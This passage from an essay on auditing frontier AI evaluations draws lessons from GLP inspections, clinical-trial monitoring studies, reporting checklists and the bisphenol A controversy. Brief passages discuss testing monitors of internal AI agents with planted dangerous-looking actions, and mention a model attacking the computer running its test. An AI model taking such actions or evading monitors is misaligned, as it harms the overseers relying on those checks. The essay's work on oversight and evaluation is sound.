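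Labelling the level would discourage a company from presenting a quick test through an API as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the assumptions behind it stop holding, for instance after a major change to the model. They propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies and with a job similar to that of the GLP inspectors. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could perform such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them, but auditors using the levels would also have to admit how little some audits can show.

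Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use different terms for a similar distinction in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" for a check on a system's results, usually after release, and "assurance" for one that also examines how people built and managed the system. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. Early results were encouraging, but neither system resembles a frontier model, and the researchers applied the method themselves.

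### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor for a company-wide audit every year from 1 January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this goes further than the California and New York laws. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

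The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety rules, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report, much as a study director would. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must keep the full report until five years after the model leaves service. New York dropped the same retention period for test records, and Illinois requires it only for the audit report.

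The auditor mainly examines whether the company has a safety framework that covers the required subjects and whether it follows that framework. An auditor might well check some individual evaluations to find out, but the Act doesn't specify how many or require anyone to regrade any runs. A company could also pass by following a weak framework. The proposed FRONTIER Act would address that weakness by having outside experts judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

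Illinois auditors will have less freedom than FDA inspectors, who may copy records. A developer must show its auditor everything reasonably necessary, but to protect its secrets it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, forbid copies and restrict note-taking. Some of these limits are reasonable when the material includes model weights or instructions for an attack. But an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and another auditor couldn't reconstruct the work. One remedy would be to keep the auditor's working papers at the company in a sealed store that the company could not alter.

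Carly Tryens makes the related complaint that audit rules in general require security and privacy but include little guidance on how to achieve them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Tryens favours an enclave, a controlled computing environment that would let auditors work with confidential material without the company handing all of it over. Tryens was writing for AVERI, Brundage's auditing organisation, which has carried out an unpaid audit involving Google DeepMind.

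It is also unclear who will do the Illinois audits. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says that the profession the Act describes does not exist. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the financial independence that the Act requires. The first audits will probably need people from both groups.

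| Check | What it examines | Single study or whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
| GLP study-based inspection | The work on one study, and its report | Single study |
| GLP facility-based and process-based inspections | Shared systems and repeated procedures | Whole laboratory |
| Government GLP inspection | The laboratory and a selection of its studies | Both |
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Competence in a list of tests | Whole laboratory |
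| UK checks on submitted evaluations | The tasks, tools and scoring of one test | One test, before its use in a study |
| AI Assurance Levels | Mainly one system at AAL-1, and company practices more fully from AAL-2 | Increasingly the whole company |
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Whole company |

A company audit can't replace a study inspection, because an auditor could find a developer's procedures excellent even while a faulty grader spoils one of its tests. Inspecting only studies isn't enough either, because the inspector sees the tests that the developer ran and may never ask about those it decided not to run.

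### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that the access AI companies have promised outside evaluators is not evidence in itself, and discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator could spend a month in a company's offices, read thousands of messages and still have no firmer evidence than a good impression.

Suppose a developer says that its monitoring software catches dangerous actions by the AI agents it uses internally. An evaluator with access can watch the software raise alarms, but can't tell from this which actions it misses. To test for misses, the evaluator could plant 100 harmless imitations of dangerous actions and count how many raise an alarm. The evaluator would have to decide beforehand what number would refute the developer's claim, and keep records that someone else could check.

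Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. The developer may choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators should be able to add their own. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. Quarterly reports would reveal gradual changes that an annual audit could miss.

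### How many records to check

Even an auditor with access to all 600 logs from Model A's final test has to decide how many to read. If a share *p* of the records is defective, the chance that *n* records picked at random include at least one defective record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When 5% of the records are defective, 59 records give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%, while 58 fall just short. (This formula assumes a very large set of records. With 600 runs, of which 30 are defective, 56 would be enough, because every sound run the auditor sets aside makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be defective.)

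| True share of defective records | Chance that 59 records include at least one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 59 makes a defect rate of 5% or more unlikely, but the log may still contain defects. That may be good enough for stray formatting errors, which hardly change the score. To find rare events that matter on their own, such as a model attacking the computer that runs the test, the auditor has to search the whole log.

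The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every defect. An auditor who overlooks four in ten will find one among the 59 records only about 83% of the time. If the auditor finds a single defective record among the 59, the true share could be from under 0.1% to about 9%, so the next step is to read more records before estimating how widespread the defects are.

Even an audit of every record would miss some faults. Auditors cannot sample runs that the team never logged, and a score that is too low because of weak elicitation will still match all 600 logs. The sample also has to be random, because an evaluator who is allowed to choose "59 typical runs" can leave out all the bad ones.

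### What the monitoring trials found

Clinical research provides the best evidence on how much checking is worthwhile. Sponsors of drug trials send staff to hospitals to check the reported data against patients' records. This is expensive, and several research groups have compared it with cheaper alternatives.

ADAMON (Brosteanu and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive monitoring visits or a lighter schedule based on each trial's risks. Sites in the extensive group received about twice as many visits. Independent auditors then examined the records of 1,618 patients at 156 of the sites and found at least one major problem for 996 patients (62%). The share was almost the same in both groups, and the results are consistent with extensive monitoring reducing it by at most about eight percentage points.

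ADAMON supports lighter monitoring, but not eliminating it, because every site had some. Major problems were worryingly common in both groups, and sending the same kind of monitor twice as often evidently didn't prevent most of them.

OPTIMON made a similar comparison in French academic studies. In a Cochrane review, Klatte and colleagues (2021) combined its results with ADAMON's and found that major problems were 1.03 times as common with risk-based monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The best estimate is almost no difference, but a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much as risk-based monitoring. Klatte and colleagues found only eight eligible studies of any monitoring method and judged the evidence limited in quantity and quality.

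The START monitoring study took place within a large international HIV trial. All 196 sites had central data checks and checks by local staff, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to annual visits as well. Monitors found serious problems for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. Because the assignment was random, the difference is probably due to visits catching problems that went unnoticed elsewhere, not to worse practice at the visited sites. The visits cost about $2 million, or roughly $36,000 for each additional participant with a detected problem if the two groups were equal in size.

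TEMPER tested whether sponsors can use warning signs to choose which trial sites to visit. Stenning and colleagues (2018) paired 42 cancer trial sites that had warning signs, such as poor data or late forms, with 42 that did not, and sent monitors to all of them. The monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the sites with warnings and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. When problems with renewing patients' consent were left out, as recommended by a committee that did not know which sites had warnings, the figures were 86% and 60%. The warnings may have had some value, but a sponsor that visited only the flagged sites would have missed serious problems at most of the others.

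Many of the problems in these trials concerned consent, which most AI evaluations don't involve, so the percentages don't apply to them. But an institute could use the same designs, randomly assigning its evaluations to a light or a thorough internal check and then having outsiders audit both groups. Until someone does this, TEMPER gives evaluators a good reason to also read logs that don't look suspicious.

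### When findings go unreported or unanswered

When an inspector finds a serious problem with a study, public beliefs about the study don't necessarily change. Seife (2015) searched FDA documents for clinical trials in which inspectors had found significant violations, and matched 57 of them to published papers. In 22 of the trials, the problems included false information. The 57 trials produced 78 papers, of which only three mentioned the inspectors' findings, and no journal later published a correction or retraction that acknowledged them.

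Seife worked from heavily redacted documents and could include only trials that could be identified, so 57 is not an estimate of how many trials have such problems. Some of the violations may also have affected one site in a large trial without changing the trial's result. But readers of those papers could not judge that, because nobody had told them about the violations. If a government inspector finds fault with an AI evaluation, the finding should appear on the same page as the score.

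Inspectors can also miss problems, as may have happened at LPT, a Hamburg-based contract laboratory that held a GLP certificate. In October 2019, animal welfare groups released undercover footage of dogs and monkeys in distress at one of its sites. Former employees then alleged that staff had altered study results and replaced an animal that died. Routine GLP inspections had not brought these allegations to light, though the allegations don't establish how many of the laboratory's studies were unreliable, if any. Inspectors usually announce their visits, while staff see the laboratory's daily work. An AI inspection system should therefore give staff a protected way to report falsified logs.

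Even a published finding may have little effect. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and independent organisations from between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that was specific, proportionate and attributed to the finding. From a larger set of 211 findings, they identified 40 cases of an effect on policy, only one of which involved binding action.

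The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company that fixed a fault without announcing it, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Companies may also have had good reasons to disagree with some findings. In any of these cases, an outsider can't tell which problems still exist, and the next evaluator may waste time rediscovering them.

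In GLP laboratories, the OECD expects the study director to answer the quality assurance unit's reports promptly and say what has been corrected. Developers could similarly respond to outside evaluators within 60 days, stating whether they have fixed a problem, dispute it or accept the risk. The evaluator would then test any fix. Details of dangerous weaknesses could stay confidential, with only the date and type of response made public.

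### Using AI models as auditors

Automated auditing could make it affordable to check every record. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a system in which ordinary software runs the checks it can do reliably and an AI model reads the work for other faults. The model comes from a different company than the one that produced the work.

Dong first gave the system scientific reports containing known errors. Software that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. The AI model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. A GLP quality assurance unit that compares a report with its raw data would, like the tracing software, miss invented data, because the report would match it.

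The two methods also complemented each other on damaged data sets. A program that checked the data against its documentation found 92 of 140 faulty items, the AI model found 65, and together they found 112. The model wrongly flagged 2.9% of the clean items, and the program flagged none.

Scientific code was much harder to check. When Dong described the task as one step of a larger problem, eight readings by the AI model flagged 73% of the defective programs but also 36% of the correct ones. When the description opened with the whole problem, the figures for the same programs were 88% and 69%, partly because the model flagged single steps for not solving the whole problem. A claim that an AI auditor "catches 88% of errors" is therefore nearly meaningless without its false-alarm rate and the instructions it received.

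False alarms matter more when defects are rare. Suppose 30 of Model A's 600 records are defective and an AI auditor performs as it did on the code when given the better description. It would flag about 22 defective records and 205 sound ones, so staff would have to reread more than a third of the log and would still miss eight defects. With the combined results from the data study, the system would flag 24 defective records and 17 sound ones, which staff could check in a day or two.

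The experiment offers some support for auditing with another company's model. On the scientific code, the outside auditor's detection rate was 47 percentage points higher than that of the model that had written the programs. But the two models also differed in ability, so the gap can't be attributed to independence alone. Dong planted the faults in the reports and data, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. Some of the "correct" code may also have contained real defects that the benchmark's tests missed, in which case the reported false alarm rate is too high.

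For Model A, the evaluator could run the software checks and an AI auditor over all 600 records, and have a person read everything they flag. The same person should also read 59 of the unflagged records, chosen at random. If none of the 59 has a defect, then probably fewer than 5% of all the unflagged records do.

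## What the final report must disclose, and whether checklists help

Auditors can confirm that every number in a report matches the logs even when the report omits information its readers need. For example, a report on Model A could truthfully give a score of 20% without mentioning that the team doubled the time limit halfway through. GLP guards against such omissions by specifying what every final report must contain.

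### What a GLP report contains

FDA's list, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, has 14 items. Many simply identify the study, such as the laboratory, the dates, the substances, the animals and the doses. Others help readers judge how far to trust it:

- the procedures in the approved protocol, with any changes to them
- every circumstance that may have affected the quality or integrity of the data
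- the calculations, the results and the conclusions
- the names of the study director, other scientists and supervisors, with each scientist's signed report
- the quality assurance unit's signed statement
- the places where the laboratory will store the specimens, raw data and final report

EPA has a parallel rule, eCFR's *Reporting of study results*. The OECD principles require a similar report, but their list of contents doesn't include the accounts of deviations that laboratories keep with the raw data. AI evaluators should follow FDA here, because few of their readers will see the raw data. If a server fault spoiled 40 of Model A's runs, the report should describe the fault and what the team did about it.

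Both systems also require the study director to correct a final report through a signed and dated amendment that identifies the change and gives the reason for it. An AI developer can replace a report on its website without telling anyone, so numbered versions with a signed list of changes would be an easy improvement.

### Four templates for AI evaluations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation. Evaluators using it describe who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their methods. Throughout, they justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

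*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more detailed. It covers benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the model report, so a developer can't earn a point by citing another paper. STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, so a report on a badly designed test can still score highly.

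Evaluation Cards are records that software assembles from published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that traces each score to a particular test, subset and scoring rule, and flags missing information. Evaluators don't have to fill in another form, but the software can only show what somebody has already published.

The fourth template is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a short guide on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED). According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote it as part of the international network's work on best practice.

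| GLP report item | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | STREAM | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and signatures | Evaluators' expertise and background, anonymised if necessary | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Details of human graders and comparison groups | Evaluator's relationship with the developer |
| Test item | Scope of the test and type of access | Model's identity and some settings | Exact version and active safeguards | Version, settings and prompts |
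| Protocol and changes | Reasons for the method | Link to any preregistration | Whether the team set thresholds before testing; changes to a benchmark's usual method | Method and reasons for it |
| Circumstances affecting the data | Limits on time, computing and access | Missing settings and known limitations | Major limits on the test's relevance | Caveats and likely errors |
| Results and conclusions | How to interpret the scores | Scores, and disagreements between sources | Uncertainty, human comparison, conclusions and what would refute them | Confidence intervals and limits |
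| Quality assurance statement | Any independent review of the methods | Not a main item | Quality control of grading; outside statement on withheld details | Human checks on automated grading |
| Storage of records | Not a main item | Data access, in the underlying framework | Not a main item | Not a main item |

The AI templates cover the meaning of a result better than GLP does. A toxicology report can meet every FDA requirement without stating what finding would have refuted its conclusion. But none of the four templates has a main item for a dated list of protocol changes, the responsible person's signature, or a retention date for the logs. An evaluator could use STREAM for the science and add those three items from GLP in half a page.

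### What a score of 83 out of 100 means

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. The 100 questions are a sample of many similar ones, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. The interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with 83 correct answers.

With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points if the true rate is 74% and about 3.1 points if it is 89%. A score of 83% is about two standard errors from either rate, so the interval extends further below the score than above it.

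A second model that gets 87 right, with an interval from 79% to 92%, may be no better than the first. Even if it got every question right that the first model did, plus four more, the difference would not be significant (*p* = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). ISED gives the overlapping intervals as the reason for caution, but requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test. A model with 94 correct answers has an interval from 88% to 97%. This overlaps the first model's interval, yet the difference between their scores is significant at the 5% level when tested directly. Reports that rank models should therefore test the difference between scores.

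The confidence interval matters most when a score is near a limit. Suppose Model A solves 12 of its 60 exercises, or 20%. The interval runs from about 12% to 32%, so the test hasn't shown that Model A is below the 25% limit for extra safeguards. The interval also doesn't account for weak elicitation, which could have made the score too low.

### What to publish and what to withhold

ISED recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. For Model A, this might look as follows.

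| Reader | What the evaluator provides | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, method, model version, protocol changes, score with its interval, conflicts of interest, one redacted exercise | Solutions, and any prompt or technique that would help an attacker |
| Government institute | All 60 exercises, the full logs and the sealed annex | Nothing needed to regrade the runs |
| Developer | The attacks that worked and the safeguards that failed | As many reusable exercises as possible |

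The developer's row is the hardest to put into practice. An evaluator who tests through an API sends every exercise to the developer's servers, so the contract has to forbid the developer from training on the exercises.

Developers also differ in what they promise to disclose about their own tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives these commitments scores ranging from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it specified what the public, governments, its staff and its board would each receive. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43%, partly because it had not committed to publishing results, although it does publish some.

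Readers can still judge a secret test if the report describes it well. Under STREAM, a report includes at least one example question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out. One of the standard's invented examples shows that the question calls for a detailed laboratory protocol and is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, but hides the pathogen. ISED suggests describing how experts created and checked the questions, and perhaps adding harmless synthetic ones. Scores from human experts and older models on the same questions also show how hard the test is.

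If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets a developer show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. The statement should be specific, such as "We read all 60 exercises, they match the published description, and we regraded 59 randomly chosen runs." A general statement like "we are satisfied with the evaluation" is not useful evidence. Readers also need to know whether the body has ties to the developer.

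Some of the most useful details to disclose aren't sensitive. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI reported a test of practical virology knowledge on which its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. But a sentence explaining that the easier version might not separate strong models would have warned readers against concluding that o3 was no better.

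### How completely developers report their tests

Developers describe what they tested much better than how the tests were set up. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, dated from October 2023 to February 2025, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for the scope of the test but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the practice, so a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed the methods and explaining why.

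Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria, choosing companies whose reports were already among the most detailed. Of the 23 relevant criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Each report met fewer on its own. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

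None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have refuted its conclusions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM. The developers published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores show what was missing in 2025, not whether companies follow the standard now.

Broader scoring systems give higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models on 23 subjects. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Among the safety subjects, deceptive behaviour accounted for the most lost points. A company can score well on broad subjects and still omit the details that STREAM requires for each test.

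Outside evaluators seem to report more fully than developers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 developer reports and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The true size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, so almost all of those studies had something to report, whereas a developer's report scored zero for each subject it skipped. The survey also left out evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons.

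The largest survey used data from the Evaluation Cards website, which held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models in 2026. Reuel and colleagues grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring rule, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. Temperature was missing from 94%, and the limit on reply length from 96%. For the 180 model-test pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained an average of 0% of these basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%.

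These gaps matter because scores often differ between organisations. In 94 of 181 cases (52%) where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the difference came from a different prompt, a different model version or a mistake.

The survey's lowest figure is for the median test, which had only 10.7% of the information that the website looks for, or 3 of 28 fields. This low score may partly reflect gaps in the database that supplies much of the information, rather than in the original paper. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a matching description in that database, so the median test had none.

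### Do checklists improve reports?

A checklist seems an obvious remedy, and animal research provides a large randomised trial of one. The ARRIVE guidelines of 2010 list what a paper on animal experiments should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015. For half of them, the journal told authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page where each item appeared. The other half followed the normal process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial, and trained assessors later read the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group each belonged to.

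The request made very little difference. No paper in either group reported everything. The median paper covered 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it, or roughly 14 and 15 of the 38 items. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which 52% of papers described without the request and 74% with it.

The trial could have missed smaller improvements because its item-by-item analysis had to correct for 38 comparisons. The share of papers that stated whether researchers had assigned animals at random was 29% without the request and 42% with it. A simple test of that difference gives *p* ≈ 0.001, but Hair and colleagues hadn't planned to examine it separately. The share reporting blinded assessment, which probably matters as much for bias, was about 19% in both groups.

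The Nature journals got better results after they made a different checklist compulsory in 2013. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 223 papers published before the change with 225 published after it, and with similar papers in other journals. Hair and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reporting improved significantly more at the Nature journals than elsewhere.

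Scores from software that rates papers for rigour show a similar pattern. According to *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, the average score at *Nature* rose by nearly two points over a few years, mainly because more authors mentioned blinding, random assignment and the sex of their subjects. The average at *PNAS*, which had published several reports calling for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. The checklist may not explain the whole rise at *Nature*. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no such checklist, and found no significant change between 2013 and 2015 in how often papers in either journal reported the animals' sex.

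Evidence on CONSORT, the main checklist for reporting randomised trials on people, supports the same conclusion. According to Hair and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, reporting appears better when journals endorse CONSORT or similar guidelines, although it is often unclear what else the journals do. Checking manuscripts against the guidelines during peer review improved reporting significantly.

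Machine learning researchers have had their own checklist since 2019, when the NeurIPS conference introduced one covering models, data, code and experimental procedures. McCaslin and colleagues call it perhaps the most successful reporting standard in the field, and other conferences have adopted similar ones. This adoption shows that conferences can get authors to fill in a form, but it doesn't show that papers became easier to reproduce. Results on the Evaluation Cards website were still missing settings in 2026, but many of those results come from leaderboards that no conference reviewed, so they don't show whether the checklist works either.

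### Why asking and enforcing gave different results

At *PLOS ONE*, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could enter a page number even if the information was missing. If authors ignored two requests for the checklist, the journal still sent their manuscript on. The Nature journals required the checklist during revision, when authors were already rewriting their papers and still needed the editor's approval.

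Unchecked claims of compliance can be badly wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examines 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to comply with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. None of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three had published a completed checklist, but there were inconsistencies between the checklists and the papers.

Enforcement is probably the main reason for the different results, but these studies can't prove it. The Nature comparison wasn't randomised, and the journals had different checklists and authors. The length and clarity of a checklist may matter too, since an editor can't enforce a requirement that careful readers interpret differently. Hair and colleagues needed 108 questions to assess the ARRIVE items, and on one of them, about the unit of analysis in a statistical test, trained assessors agreed no more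 often than chance would predict.

AI developers face even less pressure than researchers who publish in *PLOS ONE*, because they publish their own model reports and no editor can reject them. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues, in interviews for their survey of social impacts, that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results "or if regulation forces us". A template that developers may complete as they like will therefore probably have little effect on those with something to hide.

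Whoever relies on the report has to enforce disclosure. As with the review board's approval, a test could count towards a release decision only once someone outside the study team has compared about ten essential items with the logs. Software can cheaply check whether the items are present, since Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 on scoring all 50 models, but a person with access to the records has to check whether they are true. For Model A, that person would see in the logs that the time limit had doubled after run 300, and would send the report back if it didn't mention the change.

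## Whether compliance makes findings more reliable, and what it costs

An outside check can show that the report on Model A is complete and matches the logs, but not that the test was good. Toxicologists have argued for years about how much GLP compliance should count in a study's favour, and much of the argument has been about one chemical.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the resins that coat food cans. It acts like a weak oestrogen. According to the National Toxicology Program's *CLARITY-BPA Program*, a survey in 2003 and 2004 detected BPA in 93% of Americans aged six and over. By 2008, the FDA (in a draft) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had judged BPA safe at the levels people consume. They relied mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies and gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of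 which reported harm at low doses.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected to this weighting in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*. The 36 scientists argued that GLP governs record-keeping but not the quality of a study's design, the skill of its technicians or the sensitivity of its measurements. Academic researchers faced competition for grants, journal review and other laboratories' attempts to repeat their work, which the scientists thought was a harder test than GLP.

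Their strongest evidence came from positive controls, which are treatments already known to have an effect. If a positive control does nothing, the experiment probably couldn't have detected the effect. Two of the GLP studies used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a powerful synthetic oestrogen, and found no effect from it. A government panel later rejected both as unusable. A third study used a strain of rat that responded to the oestrogen in contraceptive pills only at doses more than 100 times what women take.

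The newest GLP study, in mice, had a working positive control, but it used a dose of about 100 micrograms of oestradiol per kilogram of body weight per day. BPA is roughly a thousand times weaker than oestradiol when it acts by the best-known biological route, so Myers and colleagues calculated that the test would miss any effect of BPA at doses below 10 to 100 milligrams. This would hardly matter if BPA acted only by that route, because low doses would be harmless. But they argued that cells have other oestrogen pathways through which BPA acts about as strongly as oestradiol, and that the GLP studies had not measured the resulting effects.

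Tyl (2009), who directed the rat and mouse studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that the mice had shown a first sign of oestrogen exposure, heavier wombs, at a tenth of the criticised dose. Tyl also said that nobody had ever replicated the effect of low oral doses of DES on the prostate, which would make DES a poor positive control without showing that the studies were badly done. The academic finding that started the argument about prostates came from groups of only six or seven mice, whereas Tyl's mouse study had 28 of each sex per group in each generation.

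Part of the dispute concerned the mice's prostate weight and age. Myers and colleagues had noticed that the untreated males' prostates were over 70% heavier than in other studies and suspected that staff had weighed other tissue with them. Tyl answered that prostates grow with age and that these weights were within the published range. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues reported in a later letter, *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), that the published paper gave the animals' age as about 14 weeks, while Tyl had said six months at one hearing and five months at another. The GLP archive should contain the dates needed to determine their age. But GLP's checks apply to the laboratory's final report, so a mistake can still enter the journal article that most scientists read.

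Five trade associations defended GLP on narrower grounds. In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009) agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion for accepting a study, but wanted GLP studies to carry more weight because regulators can audit the raw data, which journal reviewers rarely see. In a second letter, *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010), they denied wanting to exclude academic studies.

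A study of the weedkiller atrazine illustrates the value of keeping raw data. *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* (McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich, 2012) describes how male rats on a high dose developed mammary tumours. A later panel reanalysed the data and found that these rats had lived much longer than the untreated ones, so old age explained the tumours. The first reviewers had missed this, and the panel could correct them only because the laboratory had preserved its data. Preserving the data would not have helped, however, if the laboratory had never looked for tumours.

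The BPA studies can't show whether GLP itself makes findings more reliable. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) wrote that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found effects at low doses and that no industry-funded study had. The two groups differed in who funded them, what they measured, how many animals they used and whether they followed GLP, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

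### One set of rats, two kinds of study

US government agencies designed the CLARITY-BPA programme to bring the two kinds of research together, and it removed some of these differences. An FDA laboratory ran a two-year GLP "core study" in rats. It also supplied 14 university teams with animals raised and dosed in the same way, and with tissue from such animals. The teams didn't know which samples had been exposed. *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* (2020) explains that the teams added measurements that standard tests leave out but academic scientists had previously linked to disease.

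Staff in the core study dosed pregnant rats and then their pups at five levels from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms of BPA per kilogram per day. Some pups received BPA for life and others only until weaning at 21 days. Staff examined 20 to 26 animals of each sex per group after one year and 46 to 50 after two years. Two other groups received ethinyl oestradiol, an oestrogen used in contraceptives, as a positive control.

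This time the positive control worked. At 0.5 micrograms, more than 90% of the females had disrupted cycles by 16 weeks, and mammary cancer was more common at two years. For BPA, the National Toxicology Program concluded in 2018 that several effects at the highest dose might be real, but the differences at lower doses formed no consistent pattern.

One of those differences is hard to dismiss. Among females given the lowest dose until weaning, 22% (roughly 11 rats) developed mammary cancer, compared with 6% (roughly 3) of untreated females (p = 0.016). The programme doubted that BPA was responsible because neither higher doses nor lifelong dosing produced the same increase. It also compared the result with untreated rats from earlier experiments. Vandenberg, Prins and colleagues objected to that comparison in *Misuse of Historical Controls in CLARITY-BPA* (2019). A study's own untreated animals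 are normally the better comparison because they share its diet, cages and dosing procedure.

Chance could also have produced the result. With five doses and two dosing schedules, staff made ten comparisons for this cancer at two years. If BPA had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.016 is 1 − 0.984¹⁰, or about 15%. But females on the lowest dose for life had more abnormal patches in their mammary glands than untreated ones (14% against 0% at one year, 15% against 4% at two), though only a secondary statistical test found this significant. Someone would have to repeat the experiment at that dose to settle the matter.

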